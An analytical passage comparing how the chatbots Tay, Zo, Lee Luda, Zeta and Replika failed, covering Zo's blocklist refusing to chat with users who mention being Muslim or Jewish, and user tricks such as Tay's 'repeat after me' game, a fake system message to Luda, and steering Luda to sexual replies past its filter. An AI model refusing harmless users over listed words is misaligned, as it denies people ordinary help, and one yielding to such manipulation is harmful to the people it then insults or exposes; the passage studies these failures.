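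Microsoft advertised Tay as a chatbot that would learn, and other sources indicate that it did learn while it was online. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes Tay as continuously adding users' conversations to its main database. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, though the paper cites no source for this description. More direct evidence comes from an interview with Eric Horvitz, who was managing director of research and AI at Microsoft, in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018). Horvitz had asked senior staff to find out what went wrong, and they found no safeguards on the kind of data that Tay would "absorb and build on".

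So Tay probably added users' messages to its data without checking them. These accounts do not show how quickly a stored message could become a reply, whether it could reach strangers or only the person who had sent it, or whether the learning also changed the model's weights. They also do not link any particular offensive tweet to a stored message. Only Microsoft could do that, because it would require comparing the database at launch with the database at shutdown.

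### Testing the explanations

The order of events supports Microsoft's explanation that Tay was the target of a coordinated attack. The country, the platform and the original software stayed the same throughout the day, and Tay's output became much worse after the call on 4chan. But BuzzFeed News found that some people joined in without a plan once they saw that Tay would repeat almost anything, and the user who played the "repeat after me" game was one of them. Lee did not say how many people took part in the attack, and IEEE Spectrum writes only that a "troubling percentage" of the tweets were abusive. An attack also explains why Tay received hostile messages, but not why those messages led it to post abusive tweets.

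Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Sinders (2016), a researcher who worked on chatbots, points out in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that Tay had no such answers for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Microsoft had therefore localised Tay's topic limits for the United States, but only for a few subjects. Even those limits could be bypassed. In the "repeat after me" exchange, Tay avoided a covered subject in ordinary conversation and then posted the same idea through the game.

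Lauren Kunze, the chief executive of Pandorabots, told Quartz that people on 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt her company's chatbot, Mitsuku, and failed. Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it would retain for all users. Kunze was describing her own company's product, and the attacks may have been smaller than those on Tay. Still, if attackers from the same forum failed against a chatbot with tighter controls, Tay's design must explain a good part of the difference.

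Twitter's public setting may have contributed to Tay's failure, because attackers had an audience and could see which tricks had worked for others. In an Autostraddle discussion of Tay, one bot designer said that a bot on a website is very different from one on a platform where it can tag many people. Another argued that the context of Tay's words mattered more than whether they included bad words. Tay also ran on Kik and GroupMe and answered direct messages, so comparing its public and private replies could have partly tested this explanation. The well-known offensive replies come from public tweets, but this could be because private users were friendlier or because nobody else saw their conversations. Rinna had also been on Twitter without a similar scandal, so a public platform was not enough to cause one.

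Tay's first day doesn't show whether Americans were more likely than other users to attack a new chatbot. Microsoft intended Tay for Americans, but anyone with a Twitter account could write to it in English, and nobody knows the nationalities of the people who responded to an anonymous post on 4chan. Users in Japan also provoked Rinna, and the team behind Ruuh in India expected abuse.

**The absence of Chinese censorship.** Santa Clara University's commentary noted that some coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot. Japan is the best check on whether censorship made the difference, because it has no comparable system. BuzzFeed News observed that Microsoft had released similar chatbots in both China and Japan without seeing anything like Tay's collapse. Rinna had run in Japan for months without a major scandal, although its good record depended partly on what users asked. A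 filter for the political topics that XiaoIce avoided would not have stopped racist abuse, but users' fear of losing their accounts might have.

The strongest evidence points to missing safeguards, combined with a group of hostile users who discovered the gaps in public. The evidence for any cause specific to American culture or law is much weaker.

### Whether Microsoft should have expected it

Lee accepted "full responsibility" for not foreseeing the possibility, but he said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He argued that AI developers have to improve their systems with many people and "often in public forums", because they cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes.

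In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) reject this defence. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and argue that it always has the kind of weakness that Lee called a vulnerability. Its developers cannot know how it will behave after release, so they should expect unforeseen behaviour and limit the damage beforehand. Microsoft's own claims strengthen their case. The company had planned filters and stress tests, so it knew that harm was possible, and it had released Tay to learn from the public, so it had good reason to watch closely.

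Miller and colleagues call for a controlled learning environment with volunteers, review boards like those that approve university experiments on people, more openness about what developers do not know, and much longer testing. They also claim that human monitoring would have kept every offensive tweet from the public and led the attackers to think Tay was immune. This would have required staff to approve tweets before Tay posted them. Tay averaged 100 tweets a minute, so at five seconds per tweet, nine people working at once could have kept up, with more needed at busy times. Microsoft could have afforded this, although reviewers working at that speed would have missed some replies that were offensive only in context.

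The argument about learning does not fully explain Tay's failure, because the "repeat after me" game would have been just as dangerous in a program that never learned anything. This makes the failure look easier to foresee, since a tester could have found the problem by asking Tay to repeat a slur.

Specialists at the time also thought that Microsoft had fallen below existing standards. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, wrote that the company "certainly should have known better", since the state of the art was higher, but credited it with taking responsibility for the mistake. Schlesinger and colleagues report that people who built Twitter bots could hardly believe that Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist against hate speech. Horvitz later conceded most of this, telling Fortune that "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world", and his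 staff found that the team had overlooked basic practices for chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's account of thorough preparation with a single gap.

### Zo and its blocklist

Microsoft released Zo, its second English-language chatbot for Americans, in December 2016. It began on Kik with little publicity and later ran on Facebook Messenger, Skype, GroupMe and Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it from these services in stages during 2019. Like Tay, Zo had a young female persona and often used internet slang. BuzzFeed News reported in July 2017 that Zo used the same "technological backbone" as Tay, while Microsoft described Zo's technology as "more evolved" and declined to explain much of it. The two chatbots therefore probably shared an architecture but were not identical.

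Microsoft built Zo to avoid politics and religion. Zo appears to have used a blocklist that triggered a fixed kind of reply whenever a user's message contained certain words. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, by a writer who had talked to Zo periodically for more than a year, compares its replies to two nearly identical messages. Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" It answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" with "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". On other occasions it complained that the user was talking about politics again.

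The test is small, but it isolates the cause better than anything in Tay's history. The person, the chatbot and the situation stayed the same, and only three words mentioning a religion changed. Zo could express sympathy about bullying, so the refusal must have come from how it treated those words. The writer also received several dismissive replies on the same subject, so the refusal was not a single odd answer.

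Zo responded differently to mentions of Judaism and Christianity. When the writer said a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", Zo brushed the remark off condescendingly. When the writer mentioned going to church on Sunday, Zo kept chatting, saying it had to work afterwards. It also reacted badly to the names of Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting. If a user kept returning to a forbidden subject, Zo eventually left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye". Quartz noted that nearly all the blocked subjects matched those that trolls had used against Tay. If this is right, Microsoft's list of blocked subjects was largely a list of the attackers' favourite targets, and Zo would not talk to members of the targeted groups about their lives.

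Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and was continuing to refine Zo's boundaries, but declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah". Soon after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became somewhat milder about a few terms. It tried to change the subject in response to "Jews" or "Arabs", but still eventually left the conversation.

When a chatbot uses a blocklist, the share of blocked conversations that are harmless depends on the mix of users. In an invented example, suppose listed words appear in 40% of hostile conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. If 15% of 10,000 conversations are hostile, the list stops 600 hostile conversations and 85 ordinary ones, so about 12% of those stopped are ordinary. If only 1% are hostile, it stops 40 hostile conversations and 99 ordinary ones, and the ordinary share rises to 71%. A list that made sense for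 Tay's attackers on Twitter could therefore have mostly affected harmless users in private chats with teenagers. A safety test that counted only offensive replies would miss this because it would count every refusal as a success.

### What the blocklist missed

Zo also made remarks that its filters should have prevented. In 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter typed the name of the politician Sarah Palin, and Zo correctly avoided the subject, replying, according to Neowin, "people can say some awful things when talking politics so i don't discuss". The reporter then asked what Zo thought about healthcare. In only its fourth message, Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo remarked that years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration had led to his capture.

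The exchange suggests why a list of words can fail. "Healthcare" looks harmless, so a filter on the user's message had nothing to block. A second filter could have checked Zo's reply for the name of the Quran, but Zo had misspelled it, and an exact match would have missed it. The misspelling also suggests that a person had once written the sentence or something close to it. Microsoft said it had drawn Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and some private chats, so the remark, which the reporter certainly had not taught Zo, may have been in its data from the start.

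Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had taken action. It also told BuzzFeed News that it objected to them because they would not encourage people to keep talking. By this standard, which Microsoft also used for XiaoIce, an insult to Islam fails for the same reason as a dull answer. Zo also called Windows "spyware" that summer. Fortune reported that Microsoft adjusted Zo repeatedly after such episodes and that staff constantly monitored its conversations.

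Schlesinger and colleagues examined the more general problem of blocklists and race. Their main example is wordfilter, an open-source filter for Twitter bots that rejects any message containing a string on its list. Some entries are the stems of slurs, so the filter also blocks harmless words that contain the same letters. Its creator accepted losing words such as "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to catch more abuse. Schlesinger and colleagues object that Pakistan is a country, and that removing its name makes a whole population invisible to the chatbot. They do not claim that Zo used this filter, but Quartz's bar mitzvah example shows a similar effect.

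Schlesinger and colleagues' own conversation with Zo, in September 2017, went wrong even though it contained no forbidden words. They told Zo that they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. Zo kept track of the subject later in the conversation, which impressed them. But when they asked what it thought, with a typing error in the question, it answered "Choctaw", an Indigenous people from the southeastern United States. They suggest that Zo may have detected a reference to one Indigenous group and supplied the name of another, as if the two were interchangeable. They consider the reply racist, whatever process produced it.

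Schlesinger and colleagues also found that Zo recognised many white, male electronic musicians but had trouble recognising the names of many Black hip-hop artists. This pattern comes from informal conversations, and they give no counts. If it holds more widely, two Americans using the same version of Zo could have had quite different experiences, because Zo could discuss one user's favourite music but not the other's. A blocklist cannot fill such gaps, since it only removes material. The researchers propose training chatbots on varied and respectful conversations about race, and letting a chatbot hand over to a more specialised one when it reaches the limits of its knowledge. They did not test either proposal.

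### What changed between Tay and Zo

| | Tay | Zo |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 23–24 March 2016, and briefly on 30 March | December 2016 to 2019 |
| Main setting | Public tweets, with some private chat | Private chat, with some public posts |
| Topic limits | A few prepared answers and vulgarity filters | Broad limits on politics, religion and related words |
| Learning from users | Apparently while online, with no check on content | From past conversations, with staff releasing changes in steps |
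| Organised attack | Yes | None that Microsoft had seen by July 2017 |
| Best-known failures | Racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets | A remark about the Quran, and refusals to Muslim and Jewish users |

Tay and Zo were both Microsoft chatbots that served young people in the United States, so a difference between countries cannot explain why Tay lasted less than a day and Zo more than two years. American free speech and the absence of Chinese-style censorship may have made Tay's failure more likely, but they did not make it inevitable, since Zo operated under the same conditions.

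Comparing Tay and Zo cannot show which of Microsoft's changes mattered most, because the company changed the platform, filters and learning process together, and these changes could have affected each other. A chatbot that leaves the conversation when someone mentions Jews is a boring target, so the blocklist may have reduced attacks as well as bad replies. Starting on Kik would also have discouraged attacks, since an attacker there had no audience. Tay's notoriety may have changed users' behaviour too, either by attracting imitators or by making the prank less appealing.

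Zo's long run is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. BuzzFeed News obtained the remark about the Quran in a few minutes of private conversation, and the public learned of it only because the user was a journalist. Microsoft told Quartz that it was working with more than 100 million conversations, but gave no rate of offensive replies or wrongful refusals. The most useful comparison would have been between Zo's conversations on Twitter and on Kik in the same month. The country would have been the same, and if the filters were too, a difference in the harm rate would have suggested that the platform and the users it attracted were the cause.

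## Lee Luda in South Korea

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and suspended it on 12 January 2021. Its persona was a 20-year-old female university student who wrote like a young Korean texting a friend. By early January it had 320,000 users, 85% of them teenagers, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* gives a figure of more than 750,000 users within a month of launch.

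Users soon complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. Some also contained what looked like real people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. Luda failed almost as abruptly as Tay, but the origin of its sentences is much clearer. Other people had typed them in private conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app.

### From private messages to replies

Scatter Lab already ran two apps that analysed KakaoTalk conversations, Text At and Science of Love. People who wanted dating advice gave Science of Love their chats with a partner, and the app assessed the relationship. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, later found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's language model on about 9.4 billion of these messages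 from some 600,000 users. The company also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Luda selected its replies.

In *이루다 Overview*, a seminar presentation at Hanyang University, Yoon (2023) describes how the selection worked. Scatter Lab based an early "alpha" version on XiaoIce, so the two chatbots are related despite having different owners. The company then replaced this design with a simpler one that had two steps, retrieval and ranking.

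In the retrieval step, the system represented the conversation as a vector c and each stored sentence as a vector r, and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction:

similarity = (c · r) / (|c| |r|)

The closer the result was to 1, the better the sentence suited the conversation. A second model then ranked the best candidates based on the recent turns. Scatter Lab had tuned this model on examples that people had labelled for whether a reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Both steps used a language model that the company had trained only on conversations, because it had found that this worked better for small talk than training on text such as Wikipedia.

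The evidence suggests that Luda retrieved all its replies in this period rather than composing them. Yoon's diagram of the system contains no generator, and the regulator described the same process. *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab* reports that the company switched from a retrieval model to a generative one only with Luda 2.0, in October 2022. Some academic papers refer to the original Luda's "dialogue generation", but they seem to use the term loosely. Luda therefore took the wording of its replies from the 100 million messages in its database, and the 9.4 billion training messages influenced which sentence it chose.

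None of these accounts describes Luda adding its own users' messages to the database while it was online, so users probably drew its offensive replies from a fixed collection of sentences. The system did have an "intimacy level" that adjusted to each user, depending on how close the conversation had become. One user tried to raise it by typing a fake system message that it had gone up.

### What the message writers supplied

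On 11 January Buaeri, in *Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, reported discriminatory replies about lesbians and Black people. When a retrieved reply itself names the group it insults, someone must have written the insult earlier. Users could elicit such a reply with a leading question, but they had not put it in the database.

Scatter Lab had cleaned the database before the launch. Yoon says it removed duplicates, low-quality replies and replies that did not fit the persona. These checks would not reliably remove prejudice, because an insult can be fluent, relevant and in character for a 20-year-old. Microsoft had been stricter with the conversations on which it modelled XiaoIce's persona, leaving out people who swore or bullied.

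The problem was probably worse because the messages were private. People say things to a partner that they would not post in public, and Scatter Lab advertised that Luda had learned from conversations between real couples. A database of such messages makes a chatbot sound warm and natural, but it also contains flirting, sexual remarks and unguarded opinions. Luda sent these sentences to strangers, most of whom were teenagers.

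Personal details reached users in the same way. Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the chatbot gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the dating app. Scatter Lab insisted that it had anonymised the material, and Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* quotes its explanation that the database consisted of separate sentences containing nothing that could identify a person. Separating sentences makes it harder to reconstruct a conversation but does not protect an account number that appears within a single sentence. The regulator found that Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages used for training.

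### What the users supplied

What users wrote determined which of the 100 million sentences Luda used. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample conversation that begins with a user telling Luda to stop being a feminist. Luda answers, "I was just about to stop it!" When the user asks why it was doing such a thing, it replies, "To get your love lol". Neither reply contains an opinion about feminism. A woman could have written the first about smoking and the second about almost anything. The user brought up feminism and was hostile to it, and the system selected replies that went along with this, much as Rinna had agreed with opposite statements about Hitler.

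Some users also looked for ways around the safety filter. In another example from Cho and colleagues, the user steers Luda into a sexual reply without typing any explicit words that a blocklist could catch.

But users did not always have to provoke Luda. Cho and colleagues found conversations in which Luda raised controversial material first, although the user had shown no intention of testing it. In others, someone mentioned an everyday subject, such as the address for a chicken delivery, and received private information in return. Some of these users were astonished, while others had been hoping for such a reply. Cho and colleagues do not count the unprompted cases, so we cannot calculate how much of the harm would have remained if every user had been friendly. Still, the cases show that hostile users were not the only cause of the problem.

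### What users posted in the Lee Luda Gallery

Users talked to Luda privately on Facebook Messenger, and some posted screenshots of their conversations in the Lee Luda Gallery, a board on DC Inside, a Korean site similar to Reddit. Cho and colleagues collected 639 posts from 1 to 8 January 2021, before large numbers of trolls arrived. Three researchers classified each conversation by its content and judged from the screenshot and the post's title whether the user had been testing the chatbot.

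In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) later removed 30 posts the annotators could not agree on and turned the remaining 609 conversations into a dataset for testing language models. These conversations had the following purposes.

| Purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 300 | 49.3% |
| Technical test, such as repeating a sentence or checking its memory | 109 | 17.9% |
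| Test of its views on social issues | 70 | 11.5% |
| "Taming" or dating simulation | 59 | 9.7% |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8.4% |
| Attempt to obtain private information | 20 | 3.3% |

"Taming" means training the chatbot to be submissive or leading it, often over a long conversation, towards the user's sexual or emotional satisfaction.

The share of adversarial conversations depends heavily on the definition of "adversarial". If every test counts, it is 51%. Without the technical tests, which are often harmless, it falls to 33%, and if only hate speech and harassment count, it is 8%. A researcher comparing Luda's users with those of an American chatbot could find a large national difference just because two studies defined the term differently.

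The annotators also found the judgements difficult. Their agreement on the users' purposes was 0.604, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A sweet romantic exchange, for example, might be sincere or an attempt at taming. In *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), the same researchers labelled 104 of the 639 posts "double-faced". A typical user in this group was friendly to Luda in the conversation and then mocked it in the post's title. Anyone who had only the company's chat logs would count such a user as friendly.

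The screenshots cannot show how common any kind of conversation was. They came from one small fan community in a single week, and members chose what to post, so shocking or touching conversations were more likely to appear than boring ones. The board was also anonymous, so one person could have contributed many of the posts.

The direction of the resulting error is unknown. In the original 639 posts, 23.5% of conversations were hostile by content, meaning that they contained hate speech, controversial social issues, sexual perversion or harassment. Let q be this observed share, and suppose that users were k times as likely to post a hostile conversation as any other. The true share p would then be

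p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

If users were ten times as likely to post hostile conversations as other ones, because these were more entertaining, the true share of hostile conversations would be only 3%. If shame made users half as likely to post them, the share would be 38%. The correct value of k cannot be determined from the screenshots.

Even a correct value of p would describe only the users, because the annotators mainly classified what users wrote and did not measure how often Luda gave a harmful reply. The study is most useful as a list of things people tried with a social chatbot, which a developer could turn into tests.

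Cho and colleagues contrast their method with a 2021 questionnaire study by Park and colleagues on offensive language towards chatbots. That study examined the roles of people's ethical outlook and social competence, and of how humanlike they considered the chatbot. A questionnaire avoids the selection that occurs on a fan board because it can reach people who never post, but it depends on people remembering and admitting that they insulted a chatbot, and it does not record the chatbot's answers.

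Classifying all conversations automatically would avoid both problems if the classifier were accurate. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on the 609 posts. It identified the user's purpose correctly in 38% of them, while a program that always answered "no test" would have scored 49%. GPT-4 labeled conversations as tests when the annotators had labeled them as ordinary, and it often misclassified provocations about social issues as technical tests. Choi and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the Korean political and social context. Newer models would probably do better, but a classifier that is more accurate on one country's arguments than on another's would distort any comparison of their users.

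### Sanctions for the data

The regulator opened its investigation on 12 January, the same day Scatter Lab suspended Luda. By then users had started a hashtag campaign demanding that the service stop. The company apologised for the offensive comments and, three days later, announced that it would discard the reply database and the language model. Public pressure therefore seems to have ended the first version before any legal decision.

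On 28 April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It had never before punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Scatter Lab had argued that its privacy policy covered "new service development". The regulator rejected this argument because people who logged into a dating app could not have expected their private messages to become a chatbot's replies.

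Jo lists further violations. Scatter Lab processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, kept the data of users who had left, and collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' permission. Future of Privacy Forum puts the number of children at more than 200,000. Between October 2019 and January 2021, the company also published AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

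None of the violations Jo lists concerned hateful or sexual replies. *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, the title of a January 2021 news report, accurately summarized the legal position. Korean privacy law still affected what a later chatbot could say, because it restricted the sentences available to it. The Chinese topic filters on XiaoIce instead restricted subjects, regardless of where the words came from.

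People whose messages Scatter Lab had used also sued. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's defences that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent. According to Lee's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (2025), the court awarded each plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won, and Scatter Lab appealed. The regulator's fine, by comparison, amounts to about 172 won for each of the 600,000 app users. That user count may leave out many of the people affected, because each conversation had another participant. Kim points out that Scatter Lab had not asked for that person's consent.

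### Luda 2.0

Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on its own platform on 27 October 2022. The name and the student persona stayed the same, but a new generative model, Luda Gen 1, wrote the replies. According to Yoon, it had 2.3 billion parameters, compared with 130 million for the model that had previously selected replies. Luda Gen 1 could consider 30 turns of conversation instead of 15, as well as the time and the user's profile.

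The new design had no reply database, so the chatbot could no longer look up a stranger's message and send it, although a generator can still memorise parts of its training data. A generator is also harder to control, as Yoon notes, and needs further training for safety. Scatter Lab gave Luda ethics training and, according to the researcher Jiwon Jenn Oh, introduced an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist" for its own development work.

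Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reported that Luda and a new male persona, Kang Daon, had attracted 2 million users by November 2023, far more than the original Luda reached. The relaunched chatbot also lasted longer, but it is unclear how much the safeguards contributed because, as with Tay and Zo, the developer had made other changes at the same time, here to the model, the data and the platform. Users who came to a separate app for Luda may have been friendlier than those who tried it on Facebook Messenger during a national craze.

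### Zeta

In spring 2024 Scatter Lab launched Zeta, an app in which users act out stories with AI characters. The company distinguishes it from Luda, saying, "We built a story engine." This affects what counts as a failure, since a threat that would be alarming from a virtual friend may be part of the plot in a crime story. Concerns about younger users remain. In June 2025 users spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day in the app, according to figures in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*.

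Zeta sets different limits for different users within one country. Its default "safe mode" restricts material that Korean rules treat as harmful to young people, while adults who verify their identity can use a more permissive "unlimited" mode. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다* reports that Scatter Lab also plans to limit teenagers to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month by the end of 2026. Three hours is more than the daily average for all users in 2025, so if habits have not changed much, the limit will affect only heavier use.

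The company announced these limits on 12 October 2026, the day its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, had been summoned to testify before a parliamentary committee on the risks of chatbots. Kim did not attend that hearing or another later in the month, citing business trips. In November Scatter Lab created a safety team that reports directly to him, according to Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026).

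Apple may also have put pressure on Scatter Lab. On 7 November the company announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store, although existing users could keep the app and new ones could use the website. Apple had tightened its rules on AI-generated sexual images in October and was introducing a minimum age rating of 18 for apps with romantic or sexual AI companions. Lee Na-yeon, in *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (2026), considers these changes a likely influence, but neither company had confirmed the reason. Similar apps had disappeared from the store in the United States and Britain, while a Korean competitor, Crack, remained available. If Apple's rules were the cause, its global policy restricted a Korean chatbot before parliament did.

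Scatter Lab also offers Zeta abroad, and in July 2026 it held the app's first global contest for creators, described in Lee Na-yeon's *총상금 1억 '제타 글로벌 크리에이터 콘테스트' 개최* (2026). Zeta could eventually provide a comparison of one company's system across several countries, which Luda cannot. The available reports cover Zeta's Korean users and their limits but do not compare the characters' replies or the rate of harmful conversations between countries.

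## Replika under different national regulators

Luka, a company in San Francisco, makes the companion app Replika. Users set up a virtual companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and talk to it privately by text or voice. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Because Luka offered the app in many other countries too, Replika is a good case for checking whether the effects of a national rule stay within the country.

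### Adapting to one user and training on all of them

Zhou and colleagues noted in 2018 that Replika resembled XiaoIce in mixing retrieved and generated replies. By 2023 Replika ran on a large language model. The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises Luka's letters about how this version worked. The letters are Luka's own account. In 2025 the regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

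Luka stored each user's basic profile, conversation topics and chosen interests. As with BlenderBot 3, this data affected only the user it came from. The model based each reply on the latest messages in the conversation, so affectionate and abusive users may have elicited different answers through what they wrote.

Luka also trained the model on material from all its users. It collected reactions to single replies ("like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive"), ratings of whole conversations ("happy", "neutral" or "sad"), and snippets of conversation that showed what a rating referred to. It removed names, addresses and phone numbers, shuffled and labelled the snippets, and used them to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of data. Luka told the regulator that it did not use personal data for this purpose, which can only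 be true in the sense that the snippets no longer identified anyone. They still came from users' conversations, so Replika could show learned behaviour as well as elicited behaviour.

Such ratings record what people enjoyed, which is not the same as what was safe. One user might "love" a flirtatious reply that another would mark as "offensive", and in a shared model the larger group would normally prevail. Suppose that 60% of raters elsewhere like flirtatious replies, but only 10% of Italian raters do. If Italians supply 2% of the ratings, overall approval is

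0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 10% = 59%

These figures are invented, but Luka did describe Italians as a very small proportion of its users. It also wrote of decisions about how its language models operated "globally", which suggests that it did not train a separate model for each country. If so, Italians were using a model that mostly reflected the preferences of users in other countries.

Luka also used filters that detected words, phrases and patterns connected with self-harm, insults or murder, and prompted the model to change the subject or suggest self-help resources. Human reviewers helped develop the filters and evaluate the model.

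### Who starts harmful exchanges

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. It draws on images posted between January 2022 and December 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI, Chai and other companion apps. Of the 107,033 images, 39,554 were screenshots of chats, typically about five turns long, which a vision model converted to text with about 90% accuracy. OpenAI's moderation tool gave each turn a score between 0 and 1 for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 27% of the dialogues, at least one turn scored above 0.5.

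Chu and colleagues conclude that users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue". They counted the turn in which each side first scored above 0.5, but these counts support only a weaker claim.

| Category | Turn 1, user | Turn 1, chatbot | Turns 2–4, user | Turns 2–4, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
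| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

In the first turn, users led in every category, though only narrowly for violence, and chatbots accounted for 43% of all cases. In the next three turns combined, chatbots led in every category except self-harm. Chu and colleagues interpret the later cases as reactions to users, which is plausible, since a chatbot that first scored highly in turn two may have been answering a user who did so in turn one. However, the counts don't link the two, and chatbots had more chances to score highly because they wrote more of the turns.

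A more basic problem is that turn one is only the first message visible in the screenshot. Whoever took it chose where to start, so an earlier message could have prompted a shocking reply. The study therefore moderately supports the view that users start such exchanges more often than chatbots do, but it gives almost no support to the idea that chatbots rarely start them.

Chu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how chatbots respond. They paired high-scoring user messages with the replies that followed, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sort the replies into five types. The chatbots played along with 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10% of these messages. The pattern was different for self-harm messages, where about 12% of replies were polite refusals and 27% were incoherent or did not answer. In one example,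 a user wrote about planning to "end it" that night, and the chatbot replied, "Goodbye".

The range of 45–70% is rough. When two people checked 100 of the replies, GPT-4.1's labels were right in 61% of cases, and the errors could have raised or lowered the totals. Some of the exchanges were plainly fiction. In one message counted as violent, a user announced having murdered the chatbot's entire family. Playing along with that is less worrying than agreeing with a user who says it is funny to laugh at minorities, as one chatbot in the sample did.

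Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people post sensational snippets more often than dull ones, as the fans of Lee Luda probably did. Forum members also rewarded such posts, with humour the most common theme in their comments on harmful dialogues. The study pools several apps and gives no separate rate for Replika. The Character.AI forum grew quickly from late 2022, so part of the rise in sexual and violent language that the study found from early 2023 could reflect a change in which apps people were posting about. The study also does not divide users by country, and its data come from mainly English-speaking forums, so it cannot show whether people in China or Japan use Replika differently.

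By contrast, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the order that began the Italian case, notes that several reviews of Replika in the two main app stores objected to sexually inappropriate content from the chatbot. The regulator does not say how many reviews it read. People who leave reviews are often annoyed, and they may omit what they wrote before the offending reply. But reviews also come from people who would never join a fan forum, including those who wanted a friend and received romantic advances.

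Luka told the regulator that it had put all adult content behind a paywall, out of minors' reach. If the complaints came from people who had not paid, some of this content was reaching users despite the paywall. If they came from subscribers, some people who had paid for romance were still receiving sexual messages they did not want.

The screenshots and the reviews can both be accurate because they describe different conversations. The screenshots mostly show what happens when users push a chatbot towards sex or violence, while the reviews concern how often harm occurs when users have not asked for such content. Neither includes the number of ordinary conversations in which nothing went wrong, so neither can be used to calculate a harm rate for Replika as a whole.

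### The Italian order of February 2023

The Garante's president issued the order alone, under a procedure for urgent cases, after press reports of tests on the app. The two main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but its terms of service barred only children under 13 and let older minors use it with a parent's permission. Users needed only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. The regulator found that the app did not block users even when they said they were under age, and that it gave them replies unsuitable for children.

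Luka later said that the mobile app had checked users' ages even before the order. The Garante rejected this in its final decision, finding that on 2 February 2023 Replika had no age verification at registration or during use.

The Garante based the order on data protection law. Replika's privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data, and Luka could not rely on a contract with its users because minors in Italy cannot validly agree to one for such a service. Korea's regulator had also used privacy law, but it punished Scatter Lab for how the company had obtained and handled messages, while the Garante treated the chatbot's replies as part of the danger. The Garante also argued that the app's intended influence on users' moods, which Luka advertised as a feature, could increase the risk to emotionally fragile people.

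Luka responded by blocking the app and website in Italy, so the order removed the chatbot for Italian users instead of changing its replies.

### Changes outside Italy

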